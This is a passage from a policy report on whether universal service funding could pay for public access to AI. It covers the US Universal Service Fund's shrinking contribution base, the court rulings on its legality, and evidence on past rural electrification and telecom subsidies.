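The climb happened because the contribution base has shrunk much faster than spending. Dine and Panjwani find that the programmes' spending, in 2023 dollars, fell from a peak of $11.6 billion in 2012 to $8.33 billion in 2023. The contribution base consists mainly of revenue from interstate and international calls on landlines, mobile phones and internet-based phone services. It excludes revenue from broadband and mobile data, so when a family gives up its landline and talks over a video app, its spending moves to a service that does not pay into the fund.

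As carrier revenue fell between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, the contribution factor rose by five percentage points to raise about the same amount of money. In the second quarter the programmes needed $2.02 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor to Hit 37% in Q2* (2026), and the factor was 37%. Applying the FCC's formula in reverse gives carrier revenue of about $7.5 billion. For the fourth quarter, carriers expected revenue of only $6.91 billion, according to USAC's *Federal Universal Service Support Mechanisms Quarterly Contribution Base* (2026), and the factor rose to 42%, as Neenan (2026) reported in *USF Contribution Factor to Hit 42 Percent in Q4*. The same formula, applied in reverse, puts the amount needed at about $2.03 billion.

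The next jump, to 48.3%, is harder to explain by falling carrier revenue alone. If spending had stayed at $2.03 billion, revenue would have had to fall 9% in one quarter, to about $6.3 billion, after falling 12% over the whole previous year. Either customers and companies left the revenue base unusually fast, or the programmes also needed more money.

Sanyal puts voice service at about 11% of telecommunications revenue and broadband at 89%. The entire charge falls on voice service, while about 60% of the fund's money subsidises broadband. The FCC shifted the programmes towards broadband in 2011 but left the charge on telephone calls. Sanyal projected that, without reform, the factor would reach nearly 50% by 2027, which was very close.

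The burden has also become uneven across companies. Two carriers might each earn $100 million, one with $60 million from interstate calls and the other with $10 million. At a rate of 48.3%, the first would owe about $29 million and the second less than $5 million, although they may compete for the same customers. Dine and Panjwani argue that section 254 forbids this kind of inequity. Small telephone companies tend to resemble the first carrier, and national mobile companies the second.

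The FCC's safeguards are built for a much lower factor. A company that earns less than 12% of its combined interstate and international revenue from interstate service pays only on the interstate part, so that no company owes the fund more than its entire interstate revenue. But a company with $20 million of interstate revenue and $80 million of international revenue is above the 12% line, and at a 38.1% factor it owes more than $27 million. The FCC lets such a company apply for a waiver.

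The FCC has known about the shrinking base for 25 years. It opened an inquiry in 2001, when the factor was still about 7%, and issued further proposals in 2002. In 2006 it extended the charge to internet-based phone calls as an interim measure. It issued more proposals in 2012 and referred the matter to a joint board of federal and state regulators in 2014. None of this produced a permanent new formula. Redirecting part of the USF to pay for AI access, as Frazier suggests, would draw on the same shrinking telephone revenue.

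### The Fischer-Luján draft

Congress has been working on its own answer. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, helped start a working group on the fund in 2023. The group reconvened in 2025 and now includes Senator Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, and Representatives Doris Matsui, a Democrat, and Richard Hudson, a Republican. On 9 October 2026, Neenan (2026) reported in *USF Working Group ‘Getting Closer and Closer’ to Discussion Draft* that the group was close to a draft it could publish for comment.

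Fox News obtained a draft of Fischer and Luján's proposal before either senator had filed a bill. Miller (2026) reported on 19 November, in *Americans could face $100 hike in internet bills*, that the draft would charge households and businesses with broadband connections, adding up to $100 to internet bills. It would also raise the existing charge on mobile phone lines and put no cap on the fund's spending. Fischer refused to comment on what she called "gossip intended to undermine USF reform", and Luján's office said discussions were continuing.

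Even if businesses paid nothing, the fund's $8.45 billion, divided equally among roughly 130 million American households, would come to about $65 a year each. If the $100 maximum is a yearly amount and every household paid it, the charge would raise about $13 billion. So either most households would pay well below the maximum or the fund could grow by about half.

The case for charging broadband is that a wider base would allow a lower rate. Sanyal estimates that including broadband revenue would have cut the 34.5% factor of 2024 to between 3% and 4%. A household with $10 of assessable calls and a $70 broadband bill now pays up to $4.83 on the calls and nothing on broadband. At 4% on both, it would pay $3.20. A household with the same broadband bill but no assessable phone service would go from paying nothing to paying $2.80.

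That calculation assumes that the charge on calls falls when broadband is charged too. Under the draft that Fox described, the charge on mobile lines would go up, so many households might never see the saving. A percentage charge takes more from people with expensive plans, who tend to be richer, while a flat fee on each connection would take the same amount from a basic plan as from the fastest one.

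The concern that broadband fees would hurt poorer customers is therefore serious. When the FCC declined to charge broadband in its net neutrality order, it cited an estimate that doing so could add $5 to $18 to monthly bills and would fall hardest on people with low incomes. Sanyal disputes both claims and points out that Lifeline can offset the cost for the poorest. Divided equally among households, the fund's present cost is about $5.40 a month each, close to the lower estimate. Charging every household $18 a month would raise more than three times what the fund spends. In *Coalition to Congress*, the UCC Media Justice Ministry published a joint letter in September 2026 urging the working group to keep broadband affordable.

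Others don't want new money to go into the fund yet. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican who chaired the House committee responsible for telecommunications until she left Congress in 2025, argued in a newspaper article that Congress should overhaul the programmes before it makes either broadband providers or large technology companies pay. Hearn (2026), in *Prominent Republicans Continue to Question USF’s Future without Reforms*, quotes her complaint that when an old programme is in trouble, Washington "just finds someone new to pay for it". Real spending has fallen since 2012, which counts against the idea that the fund's costs are out of control but doesn't answer her argument for fixing how the money is spent first. Her article also rejected the main alternative to charging broadband customers, which is to collect from technology companies. Keith (2026), in *USF Reform Could Put Hyperscalers,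 Data Centers on the Hook*, includes the owners of AI data centres among these companies.

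## What have the courts allowed?

Opponents of the USF charge have challenged the FCC's authority to collect it because Congress never set a rate. Consumers' Research, a non-profit advocacy group, has been fighting the charge since 2022, together with a carrier and several phone customers. The group lost 6–3 in the Supreme Court on 27 June 2025. On 15 October 2026 it won in a federal appeals court with a different argument, and that case is not over. Anyone drafting a similar fund for AI would have to work within both rulings.

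### The challenge to the charge

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and courts have long held that Congress may not transfer it to others, a rule known as the nondelegation doctrine. Congress can still let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Under that test, which dates from 1928, a court asks whether Congress made clear the policy the agency must pursue and the limits of the agency's authority.

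By its own count, the Supreme Court has struck down only two laws for delegating too much of Congress's power, both in 1935. One let the president ban shipments of petroleum products without giving him any standard for deciding when. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries. But the Court upheld a law that told an agency to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health".

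Consumers' Research challenged the 25.2% contribution factor for the first quarter of 2022 and argued that it should be zero. It claimed that Congress had given the FCC the power to tax without setting a rate or a cap, and that the FCC had then given its own power to USAC, a private company. In 2024 the full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that the combination of the two was unconstitutional. It did not decide whether either would have been unlawful alone.

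### Why "sufficient" was enough

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Supreme Court's majority, rejected the argument that Congress must set a numeric limit on the contributions. The Court had refused in 1928 and 1989 to apply a stricter test to taxes than to other laws, so she saw no need to decide whether the contributions were taxes or fees. She also reasoned that requiring a numeric limit would endanger other agencies. The Federal Reserve Board, for example, charges the regional reserve banks whatever is "sufficient to pay its estimated expenses".

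A numerical cap would not necessarily limit what the FCC collects, either. Under the challengers' rule, Congress could let the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion, but could not authorise a modest, carefully defined programme without a cap. Kagan called such results absurd.

Section 254 of the 1996 Act requires contributions "sufficient" to support universal service. Consumers' Research argued that this sets only a minimum, but Justice Kagan read it as setting a maximum too. She reasoned that someone told to order sufficient food for five people would not be following instructions if they ordered 500 boxes of pizza.

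That ceiling is only useful if Congress also decided what the money is for, and Kagan found that it had. The law names the recipients and limits what the fund can buy for them. A service must be affordable and essential to education, public health or public safety, and a substantial majority of residential customers must already subscribe to it. Congress described universal service as an "evolving level" of service, but in Kagan's reading the FCC must apply the same criteria each time it updates the list of covered services.

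This reading was narrower than the FCC's. Since 1997 the agency had said that it must consider every criterion but that a service need not meet them all. The majority upheld the fund partly by reading the criteria as mandatory, which matters a good deal for AI because most households do not yet pay for it.

The claim about USAC failed because the FCC stays in charge. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which boards of coal companies proposed prices and a government agency approved, changed or rejected them. Kagan said USAC was in the same position as those boards. The FCC appoints its directors, approves its budget and reviews its forecasts before setting the factor. Consumers' Research objected that this review was a rubber stamp. Kagan answered that USAC's figures have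 no effect until the FCC accepts them, and that this is enough.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but warned that giving such authority to an agency outside the president's control would raise a serious constitutional problem. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who also joined, doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against delegating power to private bodies.

### Gorsuch on the power to tax

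Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He first argued that the contributions are taxes, since companies must pay them and they support a government programme. He noted that several FCC commissioners have called them taxes, including Brendan Carr, now the agency's chairman.

Gorsuch considers taxation one of the greatest powers a government has. The framers required bills that raise revenue to begin in the House of Representatives, then the only chamber that voters elected directly. He accepts the intelligible-principle test for the sake of argument but thinks it is stricter when Congress delegates a greater power. The majority agrees with that general point but not with the conclusions he draws from it.

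Gorsuch then looked to history to see how much guidance Congress must give when it lets an agency set a tax. Congress set the first federal tax on spirits to the penny in 1791, and in 1861 it set the first income tax at 3% of income above $800. He found no case where the Court had let an agency impose a domestic tax unless Congress had fixed the rate. Congress had sometimes capped the total amount raised instead, but the fund's defenders could show this only for direct taxes on property. Section 254 sets neither a rate nor a cap on the total.

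Both of the older rulings that Kagan relied on involved numerical limits. The 1928 case concerned a tariff of four cents a pound, which the president could change by no more than half. In the 1989 case, an agency's total charges to pipeline companies could not exceed 105% of what Congress had appropriated. Gorsuch also rejected the comparison with charges on banks. A bank pays for deposit insurance according to its risk of failing, so the cost it creates limits what it pays. Carriers, he argued, pay for other people's libraries and schools. Kagan replied that carriers benefit from a network that includes everyone, and that many of them receive money from the fund.

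Gorsuch doubts that the majority's criteria could replace a numerical limit. Congress told the FCC to "consider" some of them and wrote that services "should" meet others. He accuses the majority of rewriting those words as commands. He adds that even the rewritten law would let the FCC buy every American a mobile phone and a plan, because most people already have them.

His last argument is that the arrangement lets Congress avoid blame. The factor rose from less than 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% in 2025 without a vote in Congress, and customers saw the cost on their phone bills. Even a cap of $5 trillion would force members to explain why they had voted for it. If Congress can avoid explaining itself here, he asks, what would stop it from letting the health secretary tax medicines to fund an "evolving level" of health coverage? His objection would also apply to an AI fund with an open-ended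 levy.

Gorsuch has the better argument on the wording of section 254. "Consider" does not normally mean "require", and the FCC had read the law his way for nearly three decades. His historical rule is weaker, because the Court said plainly in 1989 that tax laws face the same test as other laws, even though that case included a cap.

The spending record does not show whether the word "sufficient" has limited spending. Kagan compared 1999 with 2024 and found that the cost had risen only from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion after inflation. Gorsuch started in 1998 and found that it had nearly doubled. Kagan's starting point is fairer because some programmes were barely running in 1998, but neither comparison captures the peak in 2012. FCC rules also cap parts of the spending, so the agency's own restraint may have limited it as much as the word "sufficient" did.

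### A company that Congress never authorised

In a footnote to his dissent, Gorsuch observed that the challengers had not argued that the FCC lacked authority under section 254 to pass its duties to a private corporation. In *If at First You Don’t Succeed*, the law firm Wiley suggests that the dissent may have given them a roadmap. Less than three months after the dissent, Consumers’ Research's *Comments* (2025) asked the FCC to set the factor for the last quarter of 2025 at zero, partly on the ground that Congress had never authorised USAC.

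After the FCC set the factor at 38.1%, Consumers' Research went back to the Fifth Circuit, where a three-judge panel ruled on a single point. Under the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, an agency may create a corporation "to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorises it. The panel held that the FCC had created USAC without such a law, and so had exceeded its authority by using USAC's figures to calculate the factor. The judges cancelled the factor and sent the matter back to the FCC.

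The panel rejected all three possible sources of authority that the FCC had pointed to, according to Lide and Stokes (2026) in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*. The FCC relied on its general power to do what its other duties require. It also noted that Congress had let a different body, the National Exchange Carrier Association, administer Lifeline, and had later used USAC for two temporary programmes during the pandemic.

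This ruling does not contradict the Supreme Court's, which concerned the Constitution and not the 1945 Act. But the FCC's control of USAC's board, budget and policy, which helped USAC at the Supreme Court in 2025, is now awkward for the FCC. It makes USAC look more like an arm of the government, and so more like a corporation that needs Congress's permission.

The practical effect is small for now. The panel cancelled the factor for one quarter, a year after carriers had paid it, and carriers must still pay the current charge. Consumers' Research's *Petition for Review* (2025) asked for refunds, but the Supreme Court had remarked in the earlier case that a court might not be able to order them. The other cases pose a larger risk. According to Lide and Stokes, Consumers' Research has challenged every quarterly factor since the Supreme Court's decision, and they see no reason why the panel's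 reasoning would not apply to later quarters.

On 30 November 2026 the FCC asked all 17 judges of the Fifth Circuit to rehear the case. Consumer groups and NTCA, a trade association for rural broadband companies, also sought review. Neenan (2026), in *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator*, reported that the panel's mandate, the order that puts its decision into effect, was due the following week. The FCC warned that the mandate could disrupt the fund immediately. The full Fifth Circuit ruled against the fund in 2024, though the Supreme Court could review whatever that court decides this time.

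A short law naming USAC as the administrator would probably fix the defect the panel found. The FCC could also try to do the work itself. Neither step would resolve every claim the panel left undecided. Consumers' Research also argues that the financial interests of USAC and the carriers violate due process. Its *Reply Brief* (2026) adds that USAC's directors and chief executive exercise enough government power to count as federal officers, who must be appointed in the ways the Constitution specifies.

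### Could section 254 pay for AI?

Universal service funds probably can't pay for households to use AI. Congress defined universal service as an evolving level of "telecommunications services", and the Communications Act treats telecommunications as carrying information of the user's choosing without changing it. A broadband line can carry a question to an AI model and bring back the reply, but writing the reply is a different service, much closer to what the Act calls an information service.

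The Supreme Court has ruled that principles added by the FCC cannot change the conditions on what the fund may buy. Supporters of a broader reading could point out that Congress told the FCC to take account of advances in "information technologies and services". They could also cite the FCC's 2011 decision to extend the fund by adopting a new principle to support broadband networks, but that decision came before the ruling.

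AI would have trouble with those conditions even if it counted as telecommunications:

| Condition in section 254 | How AI would probably fare |
|---|---|
| Essential to education, public health or public safety | Arguable, and stronger for some uses than others |
| A substantial majority of residential customers subscribe | Doubtful for paid agents; unclear whether a free chatbot account counts as a subscription |
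| Telecommunications carriers are deploying it in public networks | Weak, because AI companies supply most of it |
| Available at affordable rates | Possible for a basic allowance, harder for heavy use |

The subscription rule lets the fund bring a service to people who lack it only after the market has made that service common. Under such a rule, a government that wanted to give poor households capable AI agents while those were still a luxury would have to wait until most other households had bought them.

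The law on who must pay is just as narrow. Beyond the carriers, the FCC may charge "any other provider of interstate telecommunications" if the public interest requires it. The internet-based phone companies it added in 2006 carry calls, but a company that only sells answers from a model does not obviously provide telecommunications. Frazier's proposed charge on large frontier model providers would therefore need a new law. His alternative, redirecting the existing fund to pay for tokens, would very likely need one too.

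Courts would also be reluctant to find authority for universal AI subsidies in a law about telephone service because of the scale. They presume that Congress has not given an agency power over a question of great economic and political importance unless it clearly said so. Even $10 of AI a month for each of about 340 million Americans would cost about $41 billion a year, nearly five times the support that USAC approved in 2025.

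Schools and libraries have a better chance of getting support for AI. Other parts of section 254 let the FCC support "additional" services and "advanced" telecommunications and information services for schools, libraries and health care providers. These services need not meet the usual criteria. The FCC relied on this wording in 2024 when it announced funding for Wi-Fi hotspots that pupils and library users could take home. It could argue that an AI tutor in a classroom, or an AI account that a library lends to its members, is also an advanced information service.

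That argument is plausible but risky. The Supreme Court declined to decide whether these provisions give the FCC enough guidance, and Gorsuch noted that the challengers can still contest them. Using the provisions for AI would make an expensive new service depend on the least tested part of the law. A library scheme could reach many adults, but it would depend on local libraries and would not give anyone a right to their own allowance.

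### What a new law would have to specify

Congress could avoid most of these problems by writing a separate statute. The table's middle column gives existing law, including one ruling under appeal. The right-hand column is inference, since no court has considered an AI fund.

| Provision | Existing law | What probably follows for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Payers | Settled: Congress may let an agency set the amount that contributors pay. | Congress should name the kinds of company that pay and define the revenue that counts. |
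| Purpose | Settled: Congress must state a general policy and its boundaries. | "Access to AI" is too vague unless Congress also says which kinds of service, and for what needs. |
| Beneficiaries | Settled: naming the recipients helped section 254 survive. | "Every resident" is clear, but it does little to limit the cost. |
| Limits | Settled: a number is not necessary if other limits are real. | Congress should set a cap, a rate or an allowance for each person. |
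| Administrator | Settled: an agency may use a private body that it controls for advice. Unsettled: the Fifth Circuit requires specific authority to create one. | Congress should name the administrator, or authorise the agency to create it. |

A fund with no numeric limit would be harder to defend for AI than it was for the telephone. Kagan's pizza example works because five people can eat only so much. A household also needs only so many phone lines, but a team of AI agents can use almost any number of tokens. If Congress promised "sufficient" AI and left the quantity to an agency, the word might not limit the fund much. An allowance written into the law, with a rule for adjusting it as prices fall, would answer that objection. An overall cap or a fixed rate would do more to satisfy the three dissenters, but the fund could run short when demand rose.

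Congress would also have to drop the rule that most households must already subscribe, or replace it with another test of need. The majority relied on that rule, among other limits, when it upheld section 254, so a law without it should be stricter elsewhere.

AI companies that sell to the fund should not control the body that certifies them and forecasts the fund's spending, because that would invite the same complaint about self-interest that Consumers' Research makes against USAC. Kavanaugh's warning is also a reason not to let an independent agency set the charge. An agency that answers to the president would be easier to defend in court, but it would give the president more influence over which AI systems the public money buys.

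## Did universal service programmes work, and at what cost?

None of those rulings depended on whether the programmes were worth their cost. To judge that, economists try to estimate what would have happened without the programmes, usually by comparing places that got a subsidy with similar places that got it later or not at all. Simply counting connected farms or classrooms would overstate the programmes' effect, because some would have been connected anyway.

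### American farms

Kitchens and Fishback studied 1,377 counties with fewer than 20,000 people, mainly in the South and Midwest. They compared how each county's economy changed during the 1930s with how much the REA had lent there per farm. Because the REA favoured places near existing power lines, they adjusted for the distance to the nearest line and generating station. They also adjusted for other New Deal spending. They then tested whether the loans were associated with economic changes in the 1920s, before the REA existed. After the adjustments, the loans showed no such association, which suggests that the REA had not simply picked counties that were already doing better.

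The average loan was worth $77 per farm in 1967 prices and raised the value of farm output by about 3%. Because of the Depression, output in these counties still fell by about 12% between 1929 and 1939, but without the loans it would have fallen by about 15%. The value of farm land and buildings fell by about a sixth instead of a fifth. Infant mortality was falling everywhere, and the loans accounted for about 13% of the fall in the counties that received them. Kitchens and Fishback found little effect on factories and no clear effect on population. These are averages for whole counties, where many farms still had no power, so the effect on a connected farm was presumably larger.

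The cost to taxpayers was low. Kitchens and Fishback estimate that the low interest rates were worth 18% to 26% of each loan, depending on what a private lender would have charged. On the typical loan of $230,000 for 800 customers, that is a one-time subsidy of roughly $50 to $75 per customer. This estimate leaves out the help of the REA's engineers, lawyers and trainers, which is harder to price. Nearly all the REA's borrowers repaid their loans, whereas the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, another New Deal lender, foreclosed on 20% of its loans.

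*Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) looked at a longer period and at all sources of rural power, not only the REA. It followed 2,162 rural counties from 1930 to 2000 and used the opening of large power plants to identify which counties got electricity early. A nearby plant made a rural line cheaper to supply, but rural customers used less than a tenth of a typical plant's output, so companies probably did not choose sites with farmers in mind.

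In the short run, electricity raised farm employment and property values but had no clear effect on local incomes. Lewis and Severnini estimate that a typical farm would have given up 24% of its yearly income, about $2,400 in 1990 prices, to get power. They attribute 60% of the benefit to better living conditions at home, which income figures don't capture, and the rest to farm production.

The 24% is uncertain because Lewis and Severnini inferred it from land prices, not from what farmers were observed to pay. Being ten miles closer to a large plant raised the value of farmland by about 0.45% and the share of farms with electricity by about a third of a percentage point. They divided the first effect by the second to get the value of full access. If a nearby plant raised land prices in any way other than by bringing electricity to farms, the division would multiply that error by almost 300.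 Still, the estimate could be much too high and benefits would exceed costs. A mile of line cost less than $7,200 under the REA, and at their estimate the benefits to just two farms would have covered that within two years.

Getting power early also had lasting effects. By 2000, counties that got most of their improved access in the 1930s had 15% more people than similar counties that got it in the 1940s and 1950s. Early counties near cities became suburbs and lost farmland, while in remote ones farms became more productive and other local businesses grew. But some of this growth may have moved from the late counties to the early ones. The comparison measures the advantage of having electricity before other counties, which a universal programme is meant to remove.

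### Kenya's price experiment

*Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2019) uses randomly assigned connection prices, which historians of the REA cannot do. The researchers worked with Kenya's rural electrification agency in 150 communities that already had a transformer but where about 95% of households had no connection. In 2014 they randomly divided the communities into groups and offered 2,289 households a connection at different prices. Households offered a discount had eight weeks to accept.

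| Price of a connection | Share of households that bought it |
|---|---|
| $398 (the normal price) | 1.3% |
| $284 | 7.1% |
| $171 | 23.7% |
| Free | Nearly all |

The government had expected far more people to buy at $171, its planned national price. From these figures, Lee and colleagues calculated that the most households would have paid was $147 on average. Connecting each household would have cost $739 even if everyone in the community had joined and shared the fixed costs. In the actual projects, where fewer people joined, it cost $1,226.

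They also surveyed the households about 16 and 32 months after connection and found no clear effect on wealth, spending, health or children's test scores. People with electricity worked somewhat longer hours and said they were more satisfied with their lives, although they may have said this partly out of politeness to the surveyors. At the second survey, newly connected households used about 11 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with about 50 for homes on REA lines in 1939, when most of those lines were less than four years old.

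The low demand partly reflects a lack of cash. When Lee and colleagues asked households whether they would pay $171 for a connection, 58% said yes, but only 27% did if they had to find the money within six weeks, which is close to actual take-up. When the question included a payment plan, households' answers implied an average value of about $744, which would just cover the cost of connecting a whole community. Lee and colleagues doubt those answers because people responded almost identically to plans with very different total prices. Households that got a free connection had no need to borrow for it, and their lives still changed little.

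Poor service and waste mattered too. Households waited more than six months for power, and 19% of the transformers had a long blackout, lasting four months on average. Contractors put up 21% fewer poles than planned but charged about the full budget. Lee and colleagues calculated that the programme would produce a net gain of $83 per household if Kenya fixed all these problems, made credit available and had 30 years of steady income growth.

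### India and Rwanda

India's national programme, launched in 2005, was much larger and covered more than 400,000 villages. Burlig and Preonas (2024), in *Out of the Darkness and into the Light?*, used a rule that a village qualified in the first wave only if it had a neighbourhood of at least 300 people. Villages just above and just below that cutoff are much alike, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the cutoff is probably due to the programme. Burlig and Preonas also compared districts that received money early with those that received it later, which let them study larger villages.

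The programme connected about one in seven of the rural households in the early districts that had lacked electricity. In villages near the cut-off, Burlig and Preonas ruled out an increase of more than 2% in spending per person three to five years later. They then estimated the 20-year return on fully electrifying a village.

| Village population | Estimated yearly return |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0% |
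| 1,000 | 13% |
| 2,000 | 33% |

Planners usually look for a return of at least 10% to 12%. The large villages did better because building there costs less per person and new firms appeared. But their result is much less certain, since the data for villages of about 2,000 people are consistent with anything from a small effect to a tripling of spending per person.

Evidence from Rwanda weakens the argument that three to five years is too short for electricity to change a village. *Adoption of Electricity in Rural Rwanda 10 Years after Connection*, by Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues, followed 41 communities for up to ten years after the grid arrived. Nearly half of the households still had no connection. Even among those directly under a power line, barely more than 80% had electricity. Connected households used little power, and their use did not grow over time. In an earlier version,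 Masselus et al. (2024) concluded that economic benefits could hardly justify the cost, and treated fairness as a separate argument.

### Why the results differ

Income probably explains the most. Lewis and Severnini's estimates imply that a typical American farm earned about $10,000 a year in 1990 prices, while most rural Kenyans in the experiment's area lived on less than $1,000 a head. Kitchens and Fishback do note, however, that many rural American counties in the 1930s were about as poor as developing countries are now. Kenyan households that had power before the experiment were richer than their neighbours and used about 70 kilowatt-hours a month on the same unreliable grid. Lee and colleagues found that a connection could be worth its cost at that level of use.

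Appliance ownership is closely related to income. Lewis and Severnini note that from 1934 two other federal agencies, the Electric Home and Farm Authority and the Federal Housing Administration, helped families borrow for wiring and appliances. Farm families may have equipped their homes this way, since the REA itself lent so little for wiring and appliances. The free connections in Kenya came with one light socket and two outlets, and families added few appliances. Credit alone would probably not have changed that. Companies were selling home solar systems on credit in Kenya at the time, and only 14% of the households without a discount had one by the later surveys.

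Lee and colleagues found no sign that households with recent blackouts were less willing to buy a connection, although unreliable power must reduce what a connection is worth. Average electricity use on REA lines in America roughly tripled between 1939 and 1951. Rwanda saw no similar growth, so use seems to rise over time only when incomes are also rising.

In the United States, the REA looked for about three members a mile, so its early lines went where people wanted power enough to sign up. Kenya's free offer and India's village rule, by contrast, brought power to people whether or not they had much use for it. The REA's early results are a poor guide to what full coverage would achieve, because they come from places where people had chosen to sign up and because the last farms to get a line were the most expensive to reach.

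### Classrooms online

The clearest evidence from the telephone fund comes from E-Rate, which from 1998 paid between 20% and 90% of a school's connection costs. In *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools* (2006), Goolsbee and Guryan used records from every public school in California. They chose California because it was the only state that had kept full records of school internet access from before the subsidy, as they explain in *World Wide Wonder?* (Education Next).

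By the last year of the data, schools had about 68% more connected classrooms per teacher than they would have had without E-Rate. Chicago Booth's *Closing the Digital Divide* equates an earlier version of this estimate, 66%, to speeding up internet investment by about four years. Rural schools responded much less to the discount than urban ones, even though the programme gives rural schools extra help.

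Goolsbee and Guryan found that the E-Rate subsidy had no significant effect on test scores in any subject. Their data end in 2001, only about three years after the subsidy began, when few teachers had built lessons around the internet. According to the John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank, a later study of North Carolina by Hazlett, Schwall and Wallsten found that extra E-Rate money had no real effect on results in the SAT, the college entrance test. Pupils may learn things from school internet that these tests leave out, so neither study shows that it is useless. But supporters promoted the subsidy partly by promising better learning, and there is little evidence that it had that effect.

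### Who would have had a phone anyway

Household subsidies have the same problem as E-Rate. If most recipients would have bought the service without help, each new customer costs much more than the discount. For example, a $10 monthly discount for 100 households costs $1,000 a month. If only 20 of them would otherwise go without the service, each added connection costs $50 a month.

The useful evidence on Lifeline is indirect and old. *Taxation by Telecommunications Regulation* (Hausman 1998) describes research by Hausman and two colleagues on about 55,000 households between 1984 and 1988. They found that the price of a basic phone line had almost no effect on whether people kept one. Hausman gives the price elasticity as 0.005, which means that a 10% price rise would lead one subscriber in 2,000 to give up the phone. His worked example gives one in 200, which is inconsistent with that elasticity.

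Even the higher figure is very small. If Lifeline's $9.25 monthly discount halves the price of a basic line, losing it would double what the household pays. Extrapolated that far, Hausman's example implies that about 5 of every 100 recipients would give up the phone, so the programme spends about $185 a month for each household it keeps connected. The true number of households is probably higher, because Hausman's sample included rich and middle-income households, which are less sensitive to price than poor ones. The sample also covered landlines, not the mobile plans that most Lifeline customers now have.

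A policy change in the same period supports his general point. In the 1980s the FCC added a fixed monthly charge to home phone lines, which rose to $3.50, and used it to lower the price of long-distance calls. The Consumer Federation of America warned that 6 million households would give up phone service. Instead, the share of households with a phone rose from about 91.5% in 1984 to 93.9% by the late 1990s. Poor households also made long-distance calls, so many of them saved more on calls than they paid in line charges.

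Congress tried a much larger household subsidy for broadband. The Affordable Connectivity Program, which replaced a temporary pandemic benefit at the end of 2021, took up to $30 a month off a qualifying household's internet bill. More than 23 million households joined. Giving that many households the full discount would cost about $8.3 billion a year, nearly as much as the whole Universal Service Fund. Congress had set aside $14.2 billion and did not add to it, so the discounts ended on 1 June 2024.

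How many of those households needed the discount to get online is disputed. In an FCC survey taken a few months before the programme ended, 68% of respondents said they had previously had inconsistent internet service or none. If all of them depended on the discount, the programme spent about $44 a month for each extra household with steady service. But respondents who hoped to keep the discount had a reason to stress how much they needed it, and those with inconsistent service already had some access.

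Customers' behaviour after the discount ended suggests that fewer depended on it. Charter, a cable company with about 5 million customers in the programme, reported a net loss of 149,000 internet customers in the second quarter of 2024, equal to about 3% of its subsidised customers. It attributed the loss mainly to the end of the discount. More may have left later, and internet companies offered cheaper deals to keep customers. Some families will also have kept their connection by cutting back on other things. In Kenya, 29% of the households that paid a reduced price for power said they had gone without basic goods to afford it. A subsidy that adds few subscribers can still relieve a poor family's budget, though cash would do that too.

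### The cost of rural lines

The High Cost programme's spending is easier to measure than its benefits. Its $4.55 billion for 2025 works out to about $460 a year, or $38 a month, for each of the nearly 10 million locations that carriers had reported. This is a rough average, because some of the money supports older phone networks and some locations cost far more than others. It also includes any locations that carriers would have served without the subsidy.

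The average cost per subsidised home can also hide waste, because a carrier might have connected some of those homes anyway. If it would have connected half of them, each of the others cost twice the average. The REA's loans were easier to judge than a fixed monthly subsidy to a carrier, because a cooperative had to repay its loan and could not have done so if it had built lines nobody wanted.

### The cost of raising the money

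A levy costs the economy more than it collects, because some people stop buying what it taxes. Suppose a long-distance call costs 5 cents to supply, sells for 15 cents, and is worth 16 cents to the caller. If the levy raises the price to 17 cents, the caller doesn't make the call. The government collects nothing from it, and the caller and the phone company together lose 11 cents, the call's value minus the cost of supplying it.

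Hausman estimated this loss for E-Rate. The FCC planned to raise $2.25 billion a year, mostly through long-distance prices, and he calculated that the lost calls would cost the economy at least another $2.36 billion, or $1.05 to $1.25 for every dollar raised. General taxes usually cost the economy an extra 25 to 40 cents per dollar, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

He gives three reasons for the high figure. People make about 7% fewer long-distance calls when the price rises by 10%. Regulators had already added charges to these calls to support local service. The price of a call was also far above the cost of supplying it, so each lost call wasted a lot of value. In a later paper on mobile phones, Hausman (1999) estimated a loss of 53 cents for each dollar that existing taxes raised, and between 72 cents and $1.14 for each additional dollar.

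Hausman proposed raising the fixed monthly charge on phone lines instead. Almost nobody gives up a line when its price rises a little, so the extra loss would be close to zero. A flat fee is unfair to poorer households. Hausman did not measure this unfairness, but he did suggest replacing the general subsidy for local service with help only for the poor.

These estimates are almost 30 years old and can't be applied directly to today's fund. Long-distance prices have collapsed since then, so each call not made is now a smaller loss. But the contribution factor is now far higher, and customers can avoid it more easily than they could in 1998. The 7% figure also comes from studies funded by AT&T's laboratories, and AT&T wanted lower charges on long-distance calls, though Hausman notes that later estimates gave similar results.

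### What carries over to other services

The best-supported lesson is that connecting people to a service does not guarantee that they will use it. The Kenyan experiment shows this directly, and studies using different methods in India and Rwanda support it. American farms are the main exception, but they had higher incomes and better access to credit for appliances. A government that wants people to benefit from a new service should therefore measure how they use it and expect to pay for more than the connection.

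The evidence that subsidies go to people who would have bought the service anyway is good for E-Rate and weaker for Lifeline and the Affordable Connectivity Program. The size of the problem depends on how common the service already is. Hardly any Kenyan households would have bought an electricity connection at full price, so almost none of the connection subsidy went to people who would have bought one anyway, but the new users benefited little. American phone subsidies had the opposite problem, because nearly everyone already thought a phone was worth paying for. A subsidy probably does the most good when people have a use for a service but many can't afford it.

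Economists broadly agree that a levy on a narrow set of purchases distorts what people buy, and the shrinking telephone base is evidence of this. The current cost of this distortion is uncertain. Hausman's figures illustrate the risk of charging heavily for something that customers can easily stop buying.

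## Who lacks capable AI today, and why?

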